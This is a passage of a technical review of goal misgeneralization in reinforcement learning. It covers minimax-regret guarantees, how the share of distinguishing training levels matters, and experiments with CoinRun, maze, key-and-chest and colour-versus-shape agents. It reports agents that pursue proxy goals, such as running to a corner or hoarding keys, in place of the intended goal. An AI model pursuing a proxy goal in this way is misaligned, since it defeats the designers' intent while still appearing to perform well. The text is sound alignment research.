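2. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. The policy can see which level it is in, so one policy can do the best thing in every level.
3. The policy's regret at deployment is therefore at most ε. Because a single policy can be best everywhere, this regret equals the shortfall from the best possible average.

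In the example, the adversary responds to the corner policy by picking only the 100 mazes with moved cheese. The policy's average return drops from 0.99 to 0, and its expected regret is 1, the highest possible. If the agent then learns to search everywhere except the corner, its regret is 1 in the other 9,900 mazes, and the adversary switches to those. Only a policy that gets the cheese wherever it is has zero regret in every maze.

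The guarantee doesn't involve α or the proxy goal, so the designers, unlike the researchers who moved some of the coins in CoinRun, don't have to know in advance which mistake the policy is likely to make. Conversely, the theorem shows that any policy that comes within ε of the best average on every possible distribution over the levels must satisfy this objective to within ε. Another training method might still find such a policy, or cope with one particular shift, but an objective that accepts other policies can't guarantee this performance on every distribution.

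The theorem is strong partly because ε now limits worst-case regret instead of the shortfall in the training average. With ε at 0.02, an agent judged on the average can miss the cheese in 200 of the 10,000 mazes. An agent judged on worst-case regret can miss it at most 2 percent of the time in each maze, since the adversary could put all the weight on any maze where it failed more often. Getting within 0.02 of the optimum is therefore much harder under the second objective, so the two theorems don't compare equal amounts of training.

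For tasks with a clear difference between success and failure, a weaker condition is enough. Dennis and colleagues assume that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns among successes and larger than the spread among failures. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimizing worst-case regret selects a policy that does so too. The mouse's maze meets this condition, because successes earn from about 0.88, for getting the cheese on the last allowed step, to 1, and failures all earn 0. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives the same guarantee for the training game. If the agent and adversary reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the agent can solve every solvable level.

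### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers the set of levels that the designers specify. In Dennis and colleagues' method, the designers supply an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point, and the adversary chooses their values. If the set held only the original CoinRun levels, an agent that ignores the coin would have no regret in any of them and would satisfy Theorem 2. So the designers don't need to suspect a particular proxy, but the free parameters have to include whatever feature separates it from the intended goal.

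Designers also have to be able to train the agent in the resulting levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume they can once the levels are found, and think this is reasonable where a simulator or a learned model of the world can produce a very wide range of situations. If designers can't build any distinguishing level before deployment, the agent needs something other than more training, and one option is to let it ask for help when it is uncertain. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from the Berkeley research center CHAI, reports that this mostly works but that current methods have substantial weaknesses.

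#### A correct reward in rare levels

The second theorem also depends on the reward being correct in the distinguishing levels. This is easy in a game, because the program stores the cheese's location. It is harder when the reward comes from a model that has learned from examples what the designers want. Suppose such a model gives a reward whenever the mouse reaches the corner. It would reward the corner policy correctly in 99 percent of the 10,000 training mazes, but in the 100 distinguishing mazes the adversary would measure regret with the wrong reward. The corner policy would have no regret there and a cheese-seeking policy would have a lot, so training would push the cheese-seeking policy toward the corner.

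Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that a learned reward can have low error on its training data and still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimizing the policy changes which situations it meets. Training against a regret-maximizing adversary may make this worse, because the adversary concentrates on unusual situations, where a learned reward has been tested least. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and leave the problem to future work.

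#### An agent that can see which level it is in

Step 2 of the proof requires that one policy can act optimally in every level. That fails if two levels look the same to the agent but require different actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze in which the agent can't see whether the goal is on the left or the right. The agent earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. Guessing earns 0 on average, and the best policy for each maze earns 1, so the agent has a regret of 1 that training can't remove.

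Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes that pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Even an agent that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes, although the agent has nothing more to learn from them. In experiments on this setup, Beukman and colleagues found that the adversary trained the agent almost exclusively on T-mazes and that the agent did poorly on ordinary ones.

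If the ordinary mazes are the mouse's, a corner policy could also count as a solution, because its regret where the cheese has moved is 0.9, below the unavoidable 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to such cases by adding a term to the permitted shortfall. The term is the unavoidable worst-case regret minus the unavoidable regret at deployment. Here it is 1 − 0 = 1, which is more than the whole reward of 0.9, so the extended theorem rules out nothing.

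To address this, Beukman and colleagues first solve the game as usual, then hold the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose, and play a new game on the remaining levels. They repeat this until the adversary has covered all levels. In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, sometimes without any clue. Ordinary regret-based training concentrated on the levels without a clue, and the agent kept guessing even when the answer was visible. The agent trained with the modified method chose correctly whenever the answer was visible. They add that unavoidable regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well in all the levels.

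#### An adversary that finds the regret

The adversary also needs the return of the best possible policy, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with the return of a second agent that plays the same level. If the second agent also runs to the corner, both agents score 0 in a maze with moved cheese, so the estimated regret is 0 and the adversary passes over a maze it should choose. Dennis and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming that the second agent and the adversary together respond to the first agent in the best possible way.

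If the adversary always finds levels whose regret is within η of the highest, the permitted shortfall at deployment grows only from ε to ε + η. But if the adversary overlooks all the moved-cheese mazes, η is 1 when it faces the corner policy, and the bound guarantees nothing. The agent and adversary are also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Dennis et al. and Beukman et al. both acknowledge this but report that the training still helps in practice.

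#### What low regret leaves open

A policy can have low regret and still do harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that comparing a policy with the best possible one can't separate a merely suboptimal result from a harmful one. They propose comparing it with what would have happened without any agent. Suppose that in one level the best policy earns 1 and having no agent earns 0.97. A policy that earns 0.95 has a regret of only 0.05, which a slack of 0.05 permits, but the outcome is worse than with no agent. This makes no difference for the mouse, because a maze without a mouse earns 0. It could matter a lot for a system that acts where things are already going well, because the gap between the best result and doing nothing may be small.

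Finally, the theorem concerns only behaviour, so we cannot infer from it what goal the agent represents, if any. A policy could achieve low regret by seeking cheese, by seeking yellow objects if only the cheese is yellow in every specified level, or by following an enormous table of moves. This is arguably no defect within the specified levels, because Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour and all three policies get the cheese. But the policies may behave quite differently in other levels, and low regret in the specified levels does not show which one the agent learned.

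### Counting levels and counting shares

Theorem 1 depends on the proportion of distinguishing levels, not their number alone. The table applies the same simple scoring to training sets of different sizes, with a slack of 0.02.

| Mazes | With moved cheese | Share α | Training average of the corner policy | Counts as trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Yes |
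| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | No |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.90 | No |

The smallest training set in the table rules out the corner policy. Going from 10,000 mazes to a million from the same generator does not change the policy's score. Adding 990,000 mazes with the cheese in the corner, as in the third row, raises its score because the 100 informative mazes become a smaller share of the set.

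Even a share well above the slack leaves some room for the proxy. Let D be a policy's average shortfall on the distinguishing levels it trains on. These levels contribute α × D to its average shortfall in training, which can be no more than ε, so

D ≤ ε / α

With a slack of 0.02 and a share of 0.1, D can be up to 0.2. The agent could ignore the moved cheese in a fifth of those mazes, for instance whenever the cheese lies in some awkward region, and still count as trained. If the share is 0.5, the limit is 0.04. A share of 0.01 gives 2, which sets no limit because the shortfall can't exceed 1.

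Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on many levels may do little to prevent goal misgeneralization. Their domain randomization generated 256 new mazes in every training cycle of 32,768 steps, or roughly 1.5 million mazes over 200 million steps. With the cheese moved in 1 percent of mazes, the agent met some 15,000 that separate the intended goal from the proxy, and it still misgeneralized. An adversary that seeks out high-regret levels can help because it raises the share of these mazes in training, although in their tests it did not always raise it enough.

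The share of distinguishing mazes matters because real training stops early, before the agent reaches the exact optimum. Rosenfeld and colleagues' result depends on the number of training environments and not on their proportions because their learner finds the exact optimum. An agent that did the same would have an ε of 0, and then even one distinguishing maze in a million would rule out the corner policy. Longer training should shrink ε, and it did help a little in one of the environments that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested.

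If α, the share of distinguishing levels, is exactly 0, the corner policy is optimal however long training lasts. Whether a level is distinguishing depends on the proxy. If the cheese is away from the corner in half the training mazes, α is 0.5 for "go to the corner". If the cheese is also the only yellow object in every maze, α is 0 for "go to the yellow object", and moving the cheese to more places leaves it at 0.

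## Experiments that widen the training levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of levels that differed only in how often the coin was in a random, reachable place instead of at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was always in a random place. Agents trained with random coins in 2 percent of levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000) ran past the coin to the end of the level much less often than agents trained with the coin always at the end. Higher percentages reduced these failures further.

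### Coins in random places

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a 2021 blog post by jbkjr and Langosco, is an earlier account of the experiment. A reader commented that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels had cut the failures to about a third, but that agents died or got stuck more often, reaching neither the coin nor the end, as the share of levels with random coins increased. The reader suggested that a few random coins may be enough to make an agent try something more complicated than running right, but not enough to make it good at it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that 2 percent prevents goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but "reduces" would be more accurate if a third of the failures remained.

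Missed coins are an imperfect measure, because an agent that ignores the coin still touches it whenever it lies in the agent's path. Langosco and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent would pick up a coin it couldn't see, to find the failure rate of an agent that ignores coins completely. Even the agents that always trained with the coin at the end failed less often than this baseline, so they may have had a weak tendency to go for the coin. Shah and colleagues found almost no sign of this tendency in their replication.

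In the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, a script that only moves right got the moved coin in 55.5 percent of levels. If an agent that ignores coins does about as well, it misses the coin in some 45 percent of the random levels. When random levels make up 2 percent of training, those misses lower its training average by less than 1 percent. Ordinary training can easily stop that far short of the optimum, so Theorem 1 allows it to end with an agent that still runs right, though in practice training mostly found a better policy.

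Shah and colleagues widened the range of coin positions instead of adding a few coins that could be anywhere. They chose a point along the level and drew the coin's horizontal position from between that point and the right-hand end, in steps of 10 percent of the level's length. The coin then dropped until it landed on something solid. For each setting, they trained ten agents with almost 100 million levels available and evaluated each agent on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20 percent of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

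Training on a fifth of the coin positions was enough for all of them, probably in part because so many of the training levels were distinguishing levels. With steps of 10 percent, the coin could be 80, 90 or 100 percent of the way along, so it was short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels. That is over thirty times the share in the 2 percent experiment, and running straight to the end would have been a poor policy in training.

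These agents could still have learned to run to the last fifth of the level and only then look for the coin, without doing any worse in training. The camera may explain why they didn't. A CoinRun image shows only the part of the level around the agent, so platforms 85 percent of the way along look much like platforms 30 percent of the way along. A network that has learned to steer toward a coin in one place will probably do the same in the other, since nothing in the images distinguishes the two unless the end wall is in view. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results from a game where the agent can see exactly where it is.

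### Cheese near the corner

In one maze game, a mouse looks for cheese and the image shows the whole maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, varied the region's size from 1 to 16, and then tested the agents on mazes with the cheese anywhere. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the agents still headed for the corner when it had become an imperfect guide to the cheese.

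This result is less surprising given how little return the mouse can lose by following the proxy. When the cheese lies a few cells from the corner, a mouse that goes to the corner first and then takes the cheese arrives a few steps late, and even ten extra steps reduce the return by only about 1 percent. Most of these mazes do distinguish "go to the corner" from getting the cheese, even for large values of C, because a mouse could go to the corner, stay there and never get the cheese. But a mouse that only stops at the corner on its way to the cheese loses very little, so training gives it little reason to drop the habit. A second proxy, "go to the corner region and look for cheese there", loses no return in any training maze, whatever the size of the region, though as the region grows this proxy becomes harder to tell apart from simply looking for the cheese.

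Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a variant in which most training mazes had the cheese in the corner, and the rest had it somewhere in a square region around the corner. They varied the side of the square from 1 cell to 13, the full width of the maze. Domain randomization did badly at every size, including 13, where the cheese in the rarer mazes could be anywhere. The agents saw too few mazes with the cheese away from the corner for a wider region to help. Methods that raise the share of those mazes did better in some cases, even on mazes with the cheese outside the region.

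Wider training therefore failed for different reasons in the two maze experiments. In the first, every maze came from the wider region, but when that region was small, an agent could follow a location proxy and lose almost no reward. In the second, the region could be as wide as the maze, but few mazes used it.

### Episodes that end too soon

A training set can also lack variety because its episodes are too short. Shah and colleagues built a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns 1 point for picking up an apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision instead destroys the shield and the monster. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

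Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200. They made ten training runs for each length, each of at least 3 billion steps, dropped the best and the worst run, and tested each remaining agent on 100 episodes. The agents trained on 100-step and 200-step episodes behaved almost identically. Once they had destroyed the monsters, they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moves at random. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields they no longer needed, and ate fewer apples.

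The short episodes contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart, since the agents earned rewards for eating some apples but never for picking up a shield. But monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always preferred shields would have done well in training. Steps without monsters played the same role as distinguishing levels in the mazes, and there were too few of them.

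Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of learned goals, from preferring shields only when monsters are present to always preferring them. The agents trained on 25-step episodes ended up in the middle. Longer episodes fixed the problem without the designers having to list the missing situations, because skilled agents reached those situations on their own when episodes lasted long enough for the monsters to disappear.

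In another experiment from the same paper, the agent encounters the missing situations too late. It earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down on a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees. Trees grow back faster when more are standing. At each step, the chance of a new tree is about 29 percent with nine trees left, 9 percent with one, and one in a million with none. Training isn't split into episodes, so the grid never resets and the agent's earlier chopping affects how many trees it has later.

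At first the agent chopped so few trees that the grid was usually full, and chopping faster always increased its reward. It became good enough to clear the whole grid in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to spare the last few trees. It got the variety it needed only by clearing the grid, a failure that better training coverage would have prevented. When Shah and colleagues set the chance of regrowth on an empty grid to zero, the agent never recovered.

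### How many distinguishing levels are enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how agents' learning depends on the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. They built three tasks on 13-by-13 grids and mixed these distinguishing levels with ordinary ones. For each task, they tested several shares, α, from 0.00001 to 0.1, along with 0 and 1 for comparison. They trained agents for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the third task, and then tested them on 256 distinguishing levels.

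| Task | Ordinary levels | Levels that separate the goals | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10 percent |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same random cell | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1 percent |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10 percent |

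In the second task, the proxy is to go to the dish, and reaching the dish ends the episode. In the third, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce, and the proxy is to keep doing so when they are plentiful.

Below these shares, agents still did well in ordinary levels, but in levels that separate the goals they scored well on the proxy, for instance by reaching the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted the keys the agents carried, because carrying more than three is pointless with only three chests. The agents had kept some of their skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

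#### Why the thresholds differ

One likely reason the corner task needs ten times as large a share of rare mazes as the dish task is that the mouse has to learn a new skill from them. In the ordinary corner mazes, it only has to find its way to one fixed cell, so it can learn to reach cheese elsewhere only from the rare ones. In the dish task, the cheese and the dish are in a different place every time. The ordinary mazes therefore train the mouse to reach any cell, and it only has to learn from the rare ones whether to follow the cheese or the dish.

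Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested some of their corner agents on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but with the cheese in a different cell each time. As α rose, the agents succeeded for more of the cells, though they still failed for some. We would expect this if agents learn to reach the cheese a few places at a time. Under the definition of Shah and colleagues, an agent that has never learned to reach the middle of a maze might have a capability problem there, even if it walks competently to the corner. Brief extra training with the cheese moved would help to show whether the failures come from the agent's capabilities or its goal, as it did for the CoinRun agent.

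In Keys and Chests, following the proxy reduces the agent's return only slightly. Suppose the best policy opens three chests at steps 20, 40 and 60, and an agent that first makes a detour for more keys opens them at steps 60, 80 and 100. With a discount factor of 0.999, the detour lowers the agent's return by about 4 percent. If such levels make up 1 percent of training, the average training return falls by only about 0.04 percent. The loss is larger when the detour makes the agent reach the 128-step limit before opening every chest, but many levels provide little training pressure to correct the habit.

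The 1 percent threshold depends partly on the input format. The network receives a stack of 15-by-15 grids that mark where things are. In the main experiments on Cheese on a Dish, six of these grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn from. When a single grid marked the dish, all the methods, including domain randomization, were somewhat robust even at small values of α. Adding more dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to fail, even though the levels and rewards stayed the same.

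Longer training also lowers the share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent misgeneralization, as we would expect if it brings agents closer to the optimum. In the dish task, when these levels made up 0.1 percent of training, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

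The return an agent loses by ignoring the distinguishing levels does not by itself predict what share of those levels is needed to prevent misgeneralization. When 2 percent of CoinRun levels had randomly placed coins, an agent that ignored those levels would lose a little under 1 percent of its return, and most of the failures went away. When 1 percent of levels had moved cheese, a corner-seeking mouse would lose at most about 1 percent, and it continued to misgeneralize. The two games differ in what the agent sees, what skills the intended goal requires and how training is set up, so a figure like "2 percent is enough" can't safely be applied from one to the other.

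### Adversaries that choose the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with two methods that search for levels where the agent's regret is high. Both of these methods use an adversary that keeps a collection of 4,096 levels.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates batches of levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each level, and keeps the ones with the highest regret. The agent trains only on the levels that PLR keeps. If a mouse goes to the corner and misses the cheese, that maze has high regret, so PLR is likely to keep it and train the mouse on it repeatedly. PLR can't train the agent on a kind of level that the generator never produces.

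ACCEL, the second method, does the same but also edits the levels it has just used for training and keeps the edited versions with high regret. In the main experiments, it made twelve small changes to produce each edited maze, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. None of these changes moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make many variations of a maze whose cheese had already been moved, but it could not create such a maze from one with the cheese in its usual place.

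Each method also needs an estimate of the best possible return in a level. One practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in that level at any point during training. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used a program that solves each level exactly, which is possible in these small mazes but usually not elsewhere.

#### What the adversaries achieved

In almost every setting, the adversaries chose distinguishing levels much more often than the generator produced them. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when the cheese was moved in 1 percent of generated mazes, and some did so at lower shares, whereas domain randomization needed about 10 percent. ACCEL with the exact solver was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

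ACCEL's generator produced roughly 1.5 million new mazes, about as many as domain randomization did, so at the lowest share only about 16 of them would have had moved cheese. Edits never moved the cheese, so it would have appeared in at most 16 or so places outside the corner, in a maze of 169 cells. The agent trained with domain randomization failed at a share of 1 percent, even though it had seen about a thousand times as many mazes with moved cheese. As with the coins in the rightmost fifth of CoinRun, an agent can apparently generalize from a few positions if training returns to them often enough.

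The practical methods also had thresholds for α, below which the agents misgeneralized again. As α fell, the adversaries found fewer distinguishing levels to keep. PLR with the practical estimator was the least robust combination. Regret-based training also takes more computing time, because the adversary has to try out levels that the agent doesn't train on. In the two cheese tasks, a run took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

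#### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, domain randomization did better than ACCEL with the practical estimator. The adversary did not pick out the levels with many keys, although collecting too many keys was hurting the agent there. When an agent always makes the same detour for keys, its best recorded return on that level is close to its usual return, so its estimated regret is close to zero. Opening the chests quickly by luck could correct the estimate, but this rarely happens with three chests instead of ten.

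Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility made things worse, since a biased estimate can mislead an adversary that edits levels more than it misleads one that only replays them. With the exact solver, ACCEL worked well in the same task. The solver checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests, an approach that depends on the problem being small. For larger tasks in which nobody can compute the best return, the practical estimator is the more relevant test, and it failed in the most complicated of the three tasks tested.

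#### Creating levels that training never had

The guarantee for minimax regret covers every level that the adversary can reach, so what the edits are able to change matters a great deal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared four versions of ACCEL:

| What the edits could do to the cheese | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave it where it was | Robust at low positive shares, but no source of moved cheese at α = 0 |
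| Always reset it, to a random cell with probability α and otherwise to the corner | Worse than leaving it where it was |
| Sometimes reset it in this way | Between the two |
| Always move it to a random cell | Enough distinguishing levels at every share, including α = 0 |

The second version is weak because, when the generator moves the cheese in 1 percent of levels, 99 percent of the edits return it to the corner, which undoes the adversary's selection of levels. The last version prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original generator never moved the cheese. Its edits could create the missing levels, and the adversary kept them because the agent did badly on them.

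This is the best evidence in these experiments that an adversary can make up for missing coverage. But the researchers had to include moving the cheese among the possible edits, and in Keys and Chests they included swapping the numbers of keys and chests. An adversary that could only rearrange walls could not have produced levels with the cheese elsewhere.

### When nobody knows the proxy in advance

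In almost all of these experiments, the researchers varied a feature they already suspected. Langosco and colleagues moved coins because they expected agents to run right, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their two level generators around a chosen proxy. The experiments are a fair test of whether the right variety can remove a proxy, but they don't show how likely designers are to supply that variety when they don't know which proxy to look for.

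Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence about how common it is. They suggest estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when they change at test time. That estimate would be much more informative about ordinary training than another experiment on a feature already known to cause the problem.

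The agent that follows another bot between coloured spheres is a useful exception because nobody designed it to fail. Its training varied the correct order of the spheres, and the expert bot sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, which forced the agent to remember the route. But whenever a bot was present, it knew the right order, so the agent had no chance to learn that a bot could be wrong. The team that built the agent proposed training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to be selective about which ones to follow. This remedy is sensible, but it was easier to think of after seeing the agent follow a bad partner.

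Searching for possible proxies automatically relies less on foresight. Armstrong and colleagues let their trained CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without rewards. Their algorithm compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. An agent trained on the average of the two got the coin in 65.42 percent of test levels, about halfway between the original agent's score and that of an agent trained on the candidate a person chose.

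The algorithm worked without anyone naming the proxy, but it required levels in which the coin was not at the end. If the coin had been at the end of every available level, neither the algorithm nor the person could have told the two candidate goals apart. The algorithm is also proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues tested it in only one game.

Brown and Young used pairs of coloured shapes to test agents more broadly, rather than targeting one suspected proxy. They tested 298 agents with different training histories, including some that had encountered irrelevant objects in training. They found side effects that a test of a single proxy would probably miss. For example, training agents to pursue one feature sometimes made them more or less likely to pursue another.

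Brown and Young also found that goals from early training can survive later training. They trained some agents to reach one object for 3 million steps and then another for 3 million more. These agents were still drawn to features of the first object, even when the second object did not share them. Adding varied levels at the end of training may therefore be less effective than including them from the start, although the experiment changed the rewarded object and did not test this directly. The mazes were also only 8 by 8 cells. Brown and Young chose the colours and shapes themselves, so a proxy based on anything else, such as position, would not show up in their scores.

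## How an agent settles between goals that training leaves tied

Suppose two policies take the same actions in every training level but would act differently elsewhere. They earn the same return in each training level, so they have the same average return and the same regret, and neither domain randomization nor a regret-seeking adversary can favour one over the other. Training still produces a single network, and inductive bias and chance decide how it acts in new levels. Chance enters through the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on.

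Much of the choice between goals happens early in training, before the two goals are tied. Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of actions that led to more return than expected. PPO makes the largest changes to the weights that most affect those actions, so the agent learns faster to use a feature that the network already responds to. Once the agent earns nearly full reward by following that feature, it has little left to learn from.

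### Why proxies often win

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it uses features that are simpler or suit the network better, or because it gives more frequent signals of progress. They compare this with evolution, which selects for the number of descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants. Food, for example, gives feedback several times a day.

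CoinRun shows both advantages. The image covers only the area around the agent, so the coin is out of sight for most of a level, and the agent needs a rule to follow until it appears. "Go right" works as that rule and doesn't require recognizing anything. When the coin comes into view at the end wall, an agent that goes right will get it anyway.

Keys and Chests is a better example of frequent signals. In the version by Langosco and colleagues, training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the inventory pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

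An agent that collects spare keys wastes a few steps, but one that chases a picture of a key can keep doing so forever. This difference fits a theoretical result in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) that confusing a means with an end, even slightly, can be severely harmful. The danger arises when the agent can't often visit high-reward states but can often visit low-reward states that are useful as a means.

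Training may also favor simpler goals because more networks implement them. Julian and Stefan, two participants in a summer school on AI alignment, suggest this in the blog post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*. A simple goal fixes fewer of the network's weights and leaves the rest free. If a network had only three weights, a goal that fixed one of them would correspond to a surface, and a goal that fixed two would correspond to a line. A search that starts at a random point is more likely to end up on the surface. They ran no experiments, and a commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the number of solutions. If the number of solutions matters most, the starting weights should make little difference to which goal the network learns, but if early learning matters most, they could make a large difference.

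### Yellow or line-shaped

The maze with the yellow line removes most of these advantages, since the line appears at random places and the agent can identify it equally well by colour or shape. When Langosco and colleagues then offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). The agent seems to have learned to seek yellow things.

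Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked into why. They first noticed that shrinking the game's image to the 64-by-64 pixels the agent sees made line objects vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The gem and the line were also slightly different yellows. So they redrew the objects in pure colours, used a small 5-by-5 maze without dead ends, and trained a new agent, which also went for the yellow gem.

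The new maze cut each training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, which made it possible to train more than 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. The first 100 runs differed only in their random seed. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moves at random, so it was easy to tell whether an agent had kept its skills.

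Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several showed no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Nearly all moved competently. An observer who ran only the red test would conclude that the agents cared about colour, but the green test would suggest that many cared about shape.

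The explanation is that the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line appears in two of the grids and the agent can find it using either. The table shows what each grid contains when the background is black.

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
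| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

A red line appears only in the red grid, and a green line only in the green grid.

An agent that relies on the green grid can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to prefer colour. When the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, it detects both, but in that grid the line looks exactly like its training goal, so it goes to the line and seems to prefer shape. For an agent that relies on the red grid, the two results swap.

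Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation with 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. Between a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent preferred green lines to red ones explained 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. That supports the explanation but leaves 44 percent of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned shape rather than color.

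The seed mattered even more in rare cases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while keeping its skills. A designer who trained a handful of agents would almost certainly miss such a case. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say that their small maze may be too uniform for agents to learn any meaningful general feature, and they expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape.

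### Two proxies in one agent

A PPO agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much return will follow from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic in their CoinRun agent had learned different proxies.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" reports the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A map of which pixels affected the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. When the wall was made permeable, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of it. An actor that followed the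 critic would have stopped there, but the trained actor kept running right every time.

Correcting the critic may not correct the agent. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could learn a proxy even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation, because the actor only has to match the critic's judgements on the training levels.

An agent may also fail to settle on any one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger trained agents in a simple environment where the designers could specify some goals explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues on a given occasion.

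### Goals left over from earlier training

Training often runs in stages, and Brown and Young found that preferences from an early stage can survive a later one. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal, for a total of 108 agents. The 276 test pairs included a colour and two shapes that none of the agents had been trained to reach.

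The agents' choices were coherent, judging by the 89.73 percent accuracy on held-out pairs. This is an average over nearly 300 agents, including some trained with an irrelevant object in the maze, and it excludes pairs where an agent reached the two objects at nearly the same rate.

Agents usually preferred shape to colour, the opposite of what the yellow-line maze seemed to show, but the preference varied by object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, probably because the maze walls were also black. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to their type of network, which earlier studies had also found to favour shape. Given the yellow-line maze results, it seems unwise to expect the same ranking in another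 game with objects drawn differently. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed, though their many combinations of goals partly make up for this.

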